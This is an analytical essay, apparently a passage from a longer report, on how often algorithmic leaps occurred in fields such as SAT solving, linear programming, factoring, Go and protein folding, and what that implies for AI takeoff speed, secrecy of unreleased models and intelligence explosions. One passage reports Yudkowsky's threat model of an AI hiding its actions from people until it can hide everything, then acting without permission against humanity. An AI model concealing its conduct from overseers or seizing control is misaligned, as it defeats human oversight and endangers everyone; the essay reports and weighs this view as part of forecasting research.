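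In 2021 Christiano offered prizes for experiments on how chess engines had improved, choosing chess for its unusually long history and clear measure of performance. A commenter replied that a long history implies slow progress, and that choosing a field for its consistency guarantees finding no breakthroughs. The commenter said chess had advanced by a slow accumulation of tricks, while on other problems a single paper had cut the computing power needed by 20 orders of magnitude.

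Christiano answered that he knew of very few such cases on problems anyone cared about, because the breakthroughs had come before the problems mattered. He agreed that board games are a selected group, since they offer an obvious way to start and so people started early. But he thought SAT solving and factoring were similar, and that it was better to learn from many imperfect examples than to dismiss them all. He also asked for examples of fields with breakthroughs.

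The cases support part of each argument. The maximum subarray problem fits Christiano's description, since nobody would have used its original method on a long list. Go supports the commenter, because it is also a board game with an obvious measure of strength, yet DeepMind put it about a decade ahead of its trend. Anyone who had studied only chess would have underestimated how much a game program can jump, but the error would have been about ten years of progress, nowhere near 20 orders of magnitude.

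### What the sudden gains had in common

Four possible causes recur in the sudden cases: a backlog of unused theory, hardware reaching a threshold, new money, and little earlier effort. Each also appears in fields that improved smoothly.

The CPLEX release of 1998 is the clearest example of a backlog, since its developers set out to add decades of published techniques at once. If they had spread the same tenfold gain over ten annual releases, users would have seen steady improvement of 26% a year. AlphaGo also drew on existing work, including networks developed for image recognition. Linear programming had a backlog too, in the dual simplex method of 1954 and the barrier method of 1968, but its gains arrived over many years. In factoring, ideas that specialists had known for some time helped make one part of the software three times as efficient in three and a half years. A backlog makes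 a jump possible, but whether one happens depends on how much of it developers release together.

Hardware thresholds explain some of the largest jumps outside computing. In Grace's account of intercontinental missiles, an unpowered missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The first one to succeed was therefore bound to be hundreds of years of progress ahead of the record, even if rockets had improved smoothly. Such thresholds are weaker in software. GPUs made first-order methods practical for linear programming, but the best GPU solvers were less than twice as fast on average as the best ordinary ones. Faster hardware helped AlphaGo much more, yet with a single GPU it was only about one stone ahead of its strongest rival. Chaff and CPLEX 6.5 needed no new hardware.

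New money was important for AlphaGo and AlphaFold, as it was for nuclear weapons. But IBM and DeepMind also spent heavily on chess without producing a leap in algorithms, and soon after RSA-260 was factored with $414,000 of computing, the factoring record was less than five years ahead of its trend. Language models attracted far more money than any of these, and measurements of their efficiency show no confirmed leap. When spending is already growing quickly, extra money puts a result fewer years ahead of the trend. A commenter on *a prior for technological discontinuities* estimated that a ten-thousandfold jump in spending on an AI project would have equaled slightly under four years of growth at the pace of the 2010s.

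The amount of earlier effort best explains the difference between chess and Go, and commercial vendors had likewise neglected cutting planes before 1998. AI Impacts also found many jumps in secondary features of products, such as size, which fits this explanation. Grace thinks the Paris Gun may have been possible for some time before anyone considered it worth building.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* explains why heavy effort should make jumps rarer. Researchers take the easy gains first, and then the remaining parts of the problem limit what progress on any one part can achieve. Making one step of a program instantaneous doubles the program's speed if that step took half the running time, and makes it ten times faster if the step took 90%. SAT solvers before Chaff spent more than 90% of their time on unit propagation, so improving that step could still speed them up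 a lot. Where parts can substitute for each other, total progress is the sum of many contributions, whose ups and downs partly cancel out.

AlphaFold 2 is the main exception. University groups had competed at CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, for more than two decades, so anyone judging by the number of researchers would have expected little room left for a leap.

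## Whether the leaps were foreseen and how long they took

Biologists had two years' warning of AlphaFold 2 if we count from 2018, when DeepMind won the previous CASP contest with an earlier version, or 26 years' warning if we count from 1994, when researchers first proposed using co-evolution. The table gives the lag between first publication and first large effect for seven ideas behind the candidate leaps. The last two columns give the lag from other reasonable starting points.

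| Idea | Publication | First large effect | Lag in years | From the earliest forerunner | From the first working version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause learning | 1996 | Chaff, 2001 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Attention | 2014 | GPT-3, 2020 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Karmarkar's method | 1984 | OB1, about 1991 | 7 | 23 | 7 |
| Number field sieve | 1988 | RSA-130, 1996 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 2006 | AlphaGo, 2015 | 9 | 22 | 9 |
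| Co-evolution | 1994 | AlphaFold 2, 2020 | 26 | 26 | 9 |
| Cutting planes | 1958 | CPLEX 6.5, 1998 | 40 | 44 | 15 |
| Median | | | 8 | 22 | 7 |

The lags range from five to 40 years, with a median of eight. Bixby dates the general release of OB1, the interior-point code that outperformed AT&T's, to around 1991. GPT-3 was the OpenAI model that showed how much a very large transformer could do. Using ChatGPT (2022) as the end point instead of GPT-3 wouldn't change the median.

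The choice of starting point matters more. The median rises to 22 years when counted from the forerunners, which include the barrier method of 1968, the random Go games of 1993, and a 1954 paper on the travelling salesman problem in which Bixby sees the roots of cutting planes. The median is seven years in the last column, which counts from the first version that clearly worked, such as the transformer of 2017 or a 1983 program that solved real problems with cutting planes.

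In some cases the warning was even shorter than seven years, because the last ingredient was published together with the result. Chaff's rule for choosing guesses, which produced most of its gain, first appeared in the paper that introduced Chaff. Silver and Hassabis (2016) write in *AlphaGo* that AlphaGo's value network solved a problem people had believed impossible. AlphaFold 2's design was also new. Someone who had read everything published before one of these results would have known one of the main ideas behind it, but not how to build the program. The 1998 CPLEX release is the exception, because its gain came from techniques researchers had already published.

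### What experts expected

In the mid-1980s, people who worked on linear programming generally thought the software had matured. Bixby recalls that after nearly 40 years of development, hardly anyone expected the simplex method to get much better. He calls this belief "totally wrong".

Experts were more careful in public when Karmarkar's result appeared. In the *New York Times*, Gleick (1984) quoted the computer scientist Richard Karp, who called the result's practical importance "a big surprise". Karp suspected that faith in the simplex method had kept people from testing alternatives. George Dantzig, who had designed the simplex method, warned that "the results are not all in yet". The committee that gave Karmarkar the 1984 Lanchester Prize said only that his method looked promising for certain large problems, according to INFORMS's *Narendra Karmarkar*. This caution proved justified, but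 nobody Gleick quoted predicted that the simplex method would soon become much faster too.

The only evidence on whether researchers foresaw the leap in the 1998 CPLEX release is Bixby's guess. He writes that if anyone had asked the top researchers beforehand whether a solver on its default settings could handle a significant fraction of hard real problems, "they would have said no". This is weak evidence, because Bixby helped create the product and wrote this 14 years later. It would also be a strange answer from the people who had invented the techniques, though they may have believed that cutting planes worked when a specialist adapted them to one problem, but not that a general program could apply them to everything.

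Forecasts for Go are easier to check because people attached dates to them. *Notch one more for computers* quotes a 1997 forecast in the *New York Times* that it "may be a hundred years" before a computer won. David Levy, a former Scottish chess champion, admits in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play* that he predicted around 2035, which was about 19 years too late. His chess forecasts were better. In 1968 he bet £500 that he wouldn't lose a chess match to a computer within ten years, and he won the bet. He later correctly named 1997 as the year when a program would first beat the world chess champion in a match.

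Some people who wrote Go programs came closer to foreseeing the leap. In IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, three of them wrote in 2014 that progress had slowed over the past few years but programs would eventually match the best players. One of them, Jonathan Schaeffer, thought this might plausibly happen soon, though ten years earlier he hadn't expected it in his lifetime. Silver and Hassabis of DeepMind wrote that experts had predicted it would take at least ten more years, and CNRS News' *Human vs Machine* gives a similar figure. Both pieces were published after AlphaGo had beaten a professional, and DeepMind had an obvious reason to mention pessimistic predictions.

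In 2018, between DeepMind's two wins in protein structure prediction, AlQuraishi wrote in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that if the trend continued, programs might reliably get the overall shape right in four years, with an average score of about 85. But he saw no real reason to expect that without new conceptual breakthroughs. In *AlphaFold*, the team behind Foldit, a computer game about folding proteins, also judged the problem far from solved.

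Two years later AlQuraishi heard that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved and guessed that its median score was about 80, but it was 92.4. He wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that he had never expected to see "a scientific advance so rapid". Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who had helped to assess the entries, called the advance astonishing in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021).

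AlQuraishi's forecast was about right for everyone except DeepMind. He had expected a typical error of 4 ångströms by 2022, and he judged from the next best group's results in 2020 that this would have been accurate. Levy said he was wrong because he had not foreseen that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, would take up Go. Each man had a reasonable picture of his field but was wrong about what DeepMind would do in it.

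### Three kinds of warning

People can get warning of a leap from a published idea, a promising prototype, or a performance trend that starts to change. The table shows when each kind of warning appeared and how people responded.

| Advance | Idea public | Promising prototype | Trend bends | Action beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaff, 2001 | 1996, in part | GRASP, 1996 | 1996, on some problems | Chaff's developers built on GRASP |
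| Interior-point codes, about 1991 | 1968 and 1984 | AT&T's private tests, 1984 | No | Companies began trials and rivals wrote their own codes |
| CPLEX 6.5, 1998 | 1958 | 1983 | No | Vendors did little for 15 years |
| Number field sieve record, 1996 | 1988 | 1990 | No | Specialists kept improving the method |
| AlphaGo, 2015 | 2006 | 2009, on a small board | After 2006 | Facebook and others added neural networks |
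| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | 1994 | AlphaFold, 2018 | 2014–2018 | Other groups adopted DeepMind's 2018 methods |
| Large language models, 2020 | 2014 | Transformer, 2017 | Gradually | Companies trained larger models |

A published idea preceded every advance, but often by so many years that it didn't help predict when the advance would come. Prototypes were more informative about timing, appearing two to seven years before the large effect in six cases and 15 years before it in the case of CPLEX. The table leaves out prototypes that led nowhere, so it doesn't show that a promising prototype usually leads to a leap.

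Integer programming shows how long people can ignore a good prototype. Cutting planes did well in tests in the 1980s, and around 1991 researchers at Georgia Tech released MINTO, the first general-purpose solver to use them systematically. Bixby thinks the existing commercial programs had stagnated because they were successful. Their customers were getting useful answers, and each new version was faster anyway.

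Acting early doesn't always help, either. In 1984 American Airlines began working with Karmarkar to see whether his method could help schedule crews and plan fuel loads. Its director of operations research told Gleick, "It's big dollars." Exxon and other oil companies were also studying the method. Given how AT&T's product turned out, customers who waited for other companies' codes probably did better.

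Extrapolating from past progress gave the best forecasts of timing, at least in Go and protein structure. According to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, two programs beat top professionals in 2013 with handicaps of three and four stones. At the long-run rate of about one stone a year, programs would have matched top professionals without a handicap in 2016 or 2017. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, so this simple extrapolation would have been almost two decades closer than Levy's forecast.

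That extrapolation would have been hard to trust at the time. The British Go Association notes that professionals may not have taken these exhibition games seriously, and the programmers thought progress had slowed. Many players hadn't followed the trend. After one exhibition match, the professional Takemiya remarked, "I had no idea that computer go had come this far."

The same method works fairly well for AlphaFold 2. Another gain as large as the one in 2018 would have taken the best median score on the hardest targets to about 78 in 2020, and the actual score was 87. But extrapolating from the flat scores of the previous decade would have led to a forecast of almost no progress. In integer programming, nobody could have predicted the 1998 release from the trend, and only people who read the research papers had reason to expect it.

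### What companies kept private

AT&T published Karmarkar's theory quickly but kept its programs and test results private for about five years. Copies of the paper were already circulating when Gleick wrote about it in November 1984, and a journal published it the next month. Ronald Graham, who ran mathematical research at Bell Labs, told Gleick that "a creation of pure thought cannot be protected" and expected an industry to grow out of it. AT&T patented the method anyway. Its secrecy delayed a fair test of the method but didn't secure a lasting lead, because OB1 had overtaken AT&T's product by 1989.

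DeepMind kept AlphaGo's first professional win secret for 110 days. The program beat Fan Hui, the European champion, between October 5 and 9, 2015. DeepMind announced the result on January 27, 2016, with a paper describing the method.

DeepMind became less open about its protein work. At the 2018 contest, it gave two talks with enough detail for many groups to reproduce its results right away. AlQuraishi complained that its 2020 presentation "barely resembled a methods talk", and DeepMind didn't publish the full method until July 2021, more than seven months after the results. In February 2026 its sister company, Isomorphic Labs, announced IsoDDE, a system it describes as more accurate than AlphaFold 3 (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). Scientific American reports that the company is keeping the system to itself, and that its 27-page technical report offers little help to anyone trying to achieve similar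 results.

Rivals caught up much faster when they could see roughly how an advance worked. RoseTTAFold appeared about seven months after DeepMind outlined AlphaFold 2. AlQuraishi thought universities would have needed five or six years on their own. In the 2024 contest, one academic laboratory had the three best entries for single proteins, partly because it used AlphaFold 3 well, according to Yuan and colleagues.

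People also take what they know to new companies. Gurobi's first integer programming solver came out in 2009 and was roughly as fast as the 2007 version of CPLEX. Bixby and Rothberg, two of Gurobi's founders, had worked on CPLEX for years.

### Unreleased models in 2026

Leading AI companies now use models that outsiders can't test. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They say both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff disagree about whether to release such models at all. The sources are anonymous, and the article doesn't measure the gap in capability.

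Some of what these models can do is public, though. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Other mathematicians can check a proof, whereas nobody outside AT&T could check Karmarkar's timings. But they can learn almost nothing from a proof about how the model that found it works, or whether its developers had a new idea.

Companies have used models before releasing them for years. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, as *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) recounts. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that companies appear to have used internally before release. Anthropic said that its staff had used another model, Mythos, widely during the later stages of its development, according to Charnock,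 Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

A delay hides a larger gain when the field is moving faster. Published estimates of progress in AI algorithms range from a threefold to a 60-fold saving in computing power each year. At those rates, a six-month delay hides a gain of between 1.7 and 7.7 times. That is still only half a year of progress, so secrecy can't turn steady progress into a leap, though it could hide the first six months of a real one.

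Those months matter because companies increasingly use their best models for AI research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that internal use is "upstream" of public release because it shapes what the next public systems can do and when they arrive. The first prototype of a new method and the first change in the trend may both appear inside a company while its public models still look ordinary.

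Insiders sometimes warn outsiders. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been "advancing drastically fast" since roughly the summer. As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei can see results that outsiders can't, but this also means outsiders can't check how much progress has sped up.

Regulators get some information too. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state quarterly summaries. The EU's code of practice calls for developers to describe how they have used a model, including to build other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies exactly what to disclose about internal models. They suggest publishing scores on a few tests of AI research ability after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Outsiders could then see a change in the trend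 without learning the method behind it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* adds that unclear boundaries between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" could let companies avoid their obligations.

Many researchers expect AI companies to become more secretive. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected public release. Others said that the need for revenue, leaks and a culture of boasting work against secrecy. One participant expected companies to sell smaller models trained on the output of a stronger one, and to withhold the stronger model partly so that rivals couldn't copy it by training on its output. If companies do withhold their models, outsiders would have less warning and catch up more slowly.

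So far, no country seems to have gained a lead of many years. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development, and that the US lead over China is "nowhere near that long". That judgement is about overall ability, so it doesn't show how long a company could keep one unpublished idea to itself. The protein and linear programming cases suggest a lead of several months to several years, but in both cases rivals knew at least the outline of the method.

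Amodei has since proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build a better one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require the model to be publicly available for at least 90 days first. Patel expects companies will otherwise stop releasing anything close to their best models, because the work of releasing them slows research. Under this rule, outsiders could test and study each working model before companies used it to help build the next, though they wouldn't necessarily learn the idea that made it work.

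## What the record implies for takeoff speed

The six fields had three leaps in 214 field-years of records, and none came from a single idea. Leaps are therefore rare in established fields, but the people who have thought most about AI takeoff disagree about how closely AI will resemble those fields.

### Insights and chain reactions

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether one AI project could suddenly pull ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) describes three ways in which steady work can lead to a sudden jump. In a cascade, each invention makes a different one possible, as farming led to trade, then to debt records and writing. In a cycle, the output of a process becomes its next input. An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. He thought programmers with insights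 into intelligence might gain "discontinuous advantages" over those without them.

His example of a cycle is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction depends on *k*, the average number of further splits that each split causes. If *k* is 0.9994, one split leads to about 1,700 splits in total, and then the reaction dies out. With the 57th layer in place, *k* reached 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. Fermi let it run for 28 minutes, long enough for the reaction to grow about 16,000-fold. The 57th layer was much like the 56th, but it took *k* past 1, the threshold for a self-sustaining reaction.

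A commenter replied that Fermi had used a precise model to predict which layer would start the reaction, while Yudkowsky was only warning that models can fail. Yudkowsky also concedes that self-improving AI wouldn't behave exactly like a reactor, because each improvement to a program has to be new.

Much of the takeoff debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) was about forerunners. Yudkowsky accepts that every powerful AI will have slightly weaker predecessors, but denies that a system with 95% of the final technology must have even 10% of its effect. He points out that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but haven't flown a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also notes that nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

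Christiano asked for historical examples of sudden jumps from a secret ingredient. Yudkowsky named nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers, AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2, the transformer, and the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The software examples only partly support him. AlphaFold 2 was a leap relative to the long-term trend, but he attributes it to DeepMind's skill at combining many pieces. The AlphaGo programs were borderline, and the transformer probably wasn't a leap when it appeared. These cases are better evidence that one team can jump ahead than that a single idea can produce a leap.

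### Slightly worse AI comes first

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, which Yudkowsky quotes and answers throughout the debate, argues that very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI. His main reason is that if a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much to train a weaker one and made enormous profits from it. He explains the gap between chimpanzees and humans by noting that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build spacecraft. AI developers do select for usefulness, so he expects usefulness to grow more steadily.

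He expects new ideas to follow the same pattern. In a discussion after the debate, he said that a new approach usually starts out worse than the one it replaces. In a small field, nobody may notice it until it takes the lead, but in a big one, people usually invest in it well before then. If the old method improves by 50% a year, and a new one starts at a tenth of its performance but triples every year, the new method catches up after 3.3 years. Anyone who measures both can predict this in advance.

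Even a slow takeoff would be very fast by historical standards. If the world economy doubles in four years, it grows by 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year it would take 23 years to double. Christiano gave about a 30% chance to a fast takeoff, in which output doubles within one year before it has doubled over four years, and a 10–20% chance to something like Yudkowsky's more extreme scenario.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a test that would settle their disagreement. In another of their conversations, they discussed EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky suggested that this might refute Christiano's view, but he struggled to work out how many frames its predecessor, MuZero, would have needed. Without that number, nobody can say how many years of progress EfficientZero represented.

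### Products and nations

Hanson's argument depends on how broad the technology is. In *How Different AGI Software*, written after AlphaGo's success, he accepts that a small, secretive team can sometimes improve one product a great deal. But he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do nearly every economically important mental task about as well as people, would be more like a nation than a product. A nation's output depends on so many activities that no single innovation changes it much. If a country had a thousand equally important industries and one doubled its output overnight, total output would rise by 0.1%.

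Hanson says that a dataset of software projects could change his mind if it showed that some kinds of AI program improve in unusually large and general steps. *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* (2018) proposes a quicker test. Citations are distributed among papers in nearly the same way in most academic fields, once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. If progress in machine learning came in unusually large lumps, Hanson would expect a few papers to receive an unusually large share of its citations. But he admits that if citations depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size, every field will look the same however uneven its progress.

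Yudkowsky offered AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. Hanson answered that one big advance, like one big earthquake, shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how large such events usually are, although two in a row would be stronger evidence. AlphaFold 2 came from the same company three years later. That should move Hanson's estimate a little, but each program worked in one narrow area, and Hanson was talking about broad abilities.

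In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson still considered three things rare: very lumpy advances, technologies that broadly improve abilities, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. Suppose each property occurs in one advance in ten. If the properties are independent, one advance in a thousand has all three. A reader objected that the first two probably go together, since an AI that could improve itself would both help with everything and advance quickly. If half of the broad advances are also lumpy, one advance in 200 has all three.

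AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records that he expected human-level AI to take at least a century and to come with plenty of warning. A century already looks much too long. But his view that innovation comes from many small improvements could still be right, because small improvements can add up quickly.

AI Impacts reviewed eleven arguments for expecting a large jump around the arrival of AGI, on a page last updated in May 2020. It found that none justified putting the chance of a jump above the "extremely low base rate for all technologies", but called the question open. It said it would think a jump more likely if recent AI progress included at least one substantial discontinuity on a measure that people had already worked to improve. AlphaFold 2 arrived six months after that update, in a contest that university groups had spent decades trying to win, so it seems to meet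 the condition, at least when measured against the long trend.

### A different kind of AI

In 2025, Steven Byrnes, whose review of progress in language models came up earlier, made a newer case for a sudden takeoff. He doesn't think language models will ever become superintelligent. He expects researchers to find a different and simpler kind of learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain, that needs very little computing power. He guesses that a single gaming GPU could train an AI of this kind to human level.

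Byrnes's evidence is the human brain. Its design has to fit into a fairly small genome and differs little from that of a chimpanzee's brain, yet people have used it to invent farming, computers and rockets. Despite decades of work, nobody knows how the cortex learns, so he concludes that at least one important idea about learning is still missing.

Byrnes thinks most of the work will come before the new method looks impressive. Language models reach human level quickly by imitating human writing, and he expects them to struggle to get much further. A brain-like AI would have to learn nearly everything for itself, as AlphaZero did. AlphaZero needed a lot of development to play like a good human, but little more to play far better than one. Byrnes therefore expects the step from the first impressive results to superintelligence to take 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most two calendar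 years.

That is a small amount of work, but not an absurdly small one. AlphaFold 2's paper had 18 joint first authors. If they all worked full time for the two years between contests, the step from the first AlphaFold to the second took about 36 person-years. But that step improved one ability, and Byrnes is talking about all of them.

Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come years earlier. His exceptions include Bitcoin, wheeled suitcases and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. The usual objection is that incomplete versions of the new algorithm would be useful too, so companies would notice and improve them gradually. Byrnes replies that for that to happen, something would have to hold the new AI back for years after it became useful, and he can't see what would.

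In the six fields, implementation usually held ideas back. Monte Carlo tree search took nine years to reach AlphaGo, and the shortest lag was five years. But those lags don't settle the dispute between Byrnes and Christiano, since Byrnes also expects years of obscure work. They disagree about how much of that work will remain once outsiders start paying attention. For Chaff and the 1998 CPLEX release, very little remained, because each delivered most of its gain in one version.

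### From a base rate to a forecast

In a discussion with Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger of MIRI questioned the use of base rates. He argued that whether there is an algorithm that can do science as well as people without much computing power is a fact about the physical world, and he didn't see how the usual size of past innovations could bear on it.

Past innovations are evidence about whether AI is due for a leap, even though they don't affect whether it is. A doctor starts from how common a disease is, then changes the estimate as test results come in. Here the starting estimate is a 13% chance of a leap in one field over ten years, based on the count across the six fields. Suppose someone judges that what we know about the brain is three times as likely if AI is due for a leap as if it isn't. The odds go from 13:87 to 39:87, which is a 31% chance. If the evidence is ten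 times as likely, the chance is 60%. A base rate is therefore a weak argument against anyone who has strong direct evidence, and most of the disagreement is about how strong the evidence from the brain is.

Another difficulty is choosing the reference class. SAT solving and factoring had a fixed goal, a standard test and a working method before their records began. If AI is like these fields, the main count applies directly. If it is more like flight in 1900 or biology before DNA, the rate of founding ideas is more relevant, and the main count leaves those out. Counting one founding idea for each of the six fields gave a rate of 1.8% a year, or a 16% chance in ten years, so even then a founding idea isn't likely in any particular decade.

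Evidence supports both descriptions of AI. Companies spend enormous sums on it, thousands of people work on it, and language models improve fairly predictably as they grow. Those are signs of a mature field. But its main architecture dates from 2017 and its reasoning models from 2024, and people learn language from far less text than language models do. The last point suggests that a much more efficient method is possible, but not that the method is simple or that anyone is close to finding it.

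The answer also depends on where the field's boundaries are. Airships and balloons had made flight a busy field by 1903, but few people were working on powered aeroplanes. The rule that crowded fields progress smoothly is hard to refute, because after a small group makes a breakthrough, someone can always say that the group's own speciality was uncrowded. To be useful for forecasting, the rule needs a boundary set in advance, and a sensible one is the task people pay for. By that standard, AI research as a whole is crowded, and a new learning algorithm would have to beat the best language models before it caused a jump.

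If language-model algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a leap requires a gain of about 59,000-fold. No measured gain from a single idea in the six fields comes near that size. Byrnes is predicting a change of roughly that kind, so those gains don't support his prediction, but they don't show that it is impossible either.

### A jump in ability and a jump in effects

A leap on a benchmark can have little immediate effect. AlphaFold 2 changed how biologists find protein structures, but Yudkowsky pointed out in 2021 that it had hardly affected the wider world. People could already design a vaccine in a day, and approval and other procedures took nearly all the remaining time, so designing a vaccine faster would barely make it available sooner.

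Higher prices can also offset a jump in performance. In an example from AI Impacts, guns become a hundred times as useful once their bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second, so manufacturers will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The first such gun is a leap in bullet speed, but buyers pay so much more for it that they get little extra value for their money. Nuclear weapons may have been similar. Their energy per weight jumped by the equivalent of thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate, but their destruction per dollar did not obviously jump.

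Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a broader version of the argument in *AGI is not a milestone*. They think that no particular level of ability has special significance, that AGI will have no immediate impact, and that it may not transform the economy even in the long run. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on ability. A company that gets a much better model overnight still has to redesign its work, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

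Yudkowsky agrees that regulation and habit slow adoption, but draws the opposite conclusion. Because these barriers keep AI from transforming the economy early, he expects economic growth to look normal until an AI becomes able to act without anyone's permission and kills everyone. He thinks a smooth rise in ability can produce that sudden change in behaviour. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would do nothing suspicious, because people would catch it, but once it could hide everything it would no longer have that reason to wait.

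Slow adoption protects people from effects that depend on customers, managers and regulators, but much less from what happens inside an AI company. This is because the company can use a new model for its own research on the day training ends, and the people who would have to change their habits are the ones who built the model.

### Smooth progress can still be too fast

Takeoff can be fast without leaps along the way. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and AI then makes research ten times as fast. Efficiency would grow about 2.5-fold each month and 59,000-fold in a year, yet no month would contain a leap, and nobody could point to the idea responsible. After two years, the field would have made twenty years of progress at the old rate. That is 18 years more than it would have made without the speedup, so the whole episode would count as a leap.

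Institutions that work on fixed schedules would have trouble keeping up. California receives summaries of the risks from AI companies' internal models every three months. At this speed, each summary would cover as much progress as two and a half years used to bring, or a 16-fold gain in efficiency. By comparison, the gain with which AlphaFold 2 surprised biologists took two years.

Smooth past progress in algorithms is therefore reassuring only if research continues at roughly its present speed. AI Impacts notes that feedback loops are common but very rarely grow fast enough to dominate everything else, so AI would have to be unusual for its loop to do so. Several AI companies, however, are trying to build a faster loop.

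### When AI does the research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine that loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine AI that can do every part of AI research, and ask whether the research would keep speeding up on the same computer chips. Better software lets a company run more and better AI researchers, who improve the software further. But the easy improvements run out, so each new one takes more work.

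Once AI does the research, progress will accelerate if software improves faster than research effort has to grow to sustain that improvement. Suppose efficiency triples each year, but only if the number of researchers grows by 50% a year. Tripling efficiency lets a company run three times as many AI researchers on the same chips, which is more than the 50% increase it needs, so progress accelerates. If the number of researchers had to quadruple each year, progress would slow down. Eth and Davidson find that software has probably been improving faster than research effort has been growing, which favours acceleration. They conclude that AI could become far more advanced within months.

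Scale-dependent gains could weaken their comparison. Most estimates of software progress come from years in which companies were also buying far more chips. According to Gundlach and colleagues, most of the measured gain would not have appeared without that growth. If efficiency would have risen by only 30% a year on a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI researchers would grow by 30% a year instead of the required 50%, and the acceleration would fade. A follow-up by Davidson and Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), models the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of software in more detail. Both studies rely heavily on the same earlier estimates of research returns, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

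Eth and Davidson discuss two other obstacles. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments researchers can run at once, and training a new model can take months. They reply that experiments and training runs need less compute as algorithms improve, so both could speed up. This argument is weaker for ideas whose advantage appears only at large scale than for ideas that researchers can test on small models, because the tests have to be large too.

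Limits on experiments matter for how often leaps would occur. The six fields had 1.4 leaps per hundred field-years, or 0.14 per decade. If research goes ten times as fast and each unit of research is as likely as before to produce a leap, the expected number rises to 1.4 per decade. But if experiments take a share *c* of the time and can't go any faster, speeding up everything else by a factor of *s* speeds up research as a whole by only

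$$\frac{1}{c+(1-c)/s}.$$

The table assumes that AI does everything except the experiments a hundred times as fast.

| Share of time spent on experiments | Overall speed-up | Expected leaps per field per decade | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI researchers | 1× | 0.14 | 13% |
| 50% | 2.0× | 0.28 | 24% |
| 10% | 9.2× | 1.3 | 72% |
| 1% | 50× | 7.0 | 99.9% |

The share of research time spent on experiments therefore matters more than how fast the AI can think. If experiments take half the time, even infinitely fast thinking can only double the pace. Where experiments are quick, as in SAT solving, this limit would be much weaker than in training large models.

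The figures in the last two columns are probably too high because they assume that good ideas don't get harder to find, whereas Eth and Davidson assume in their model that they do. Each leap in the table is worth ten years of progress at the old rate, but a field moving 9.2 times as fast would make that much progress in about 13 months. A leap might therefore not seem remarkable to people in the field, though it would to people outside it, whose lives still run at the old speed.

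AI agents have worked on SAT solving and factoring, but they have mostly refined existing methods. AI has not yet produced a successor to clause learning in SAT solving or to the number field sieve in factoring.

### Proofs of famous problems

In mathematics, AI has done something much closer to producing a great idea on request. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced on November 20 that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture, made in 1859, limits how far the number of primes below any given point can differ from a simple estimate. Two months earlier, OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. On November 20, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also announced a stronger result on those equations.

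These results weaken one argument for gradual progress, that a hard problem will stay hard because so many clever people have failed to solve it. In 2025 Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis as his example of a problem that could stay open for a long time despite fame and a million-dollar prize, though he added that its proof might turn out to be short. AI settled the hypothesis the next year. If a simple but elusive learning algorithm exists, AI may also find it sooner than people would have.

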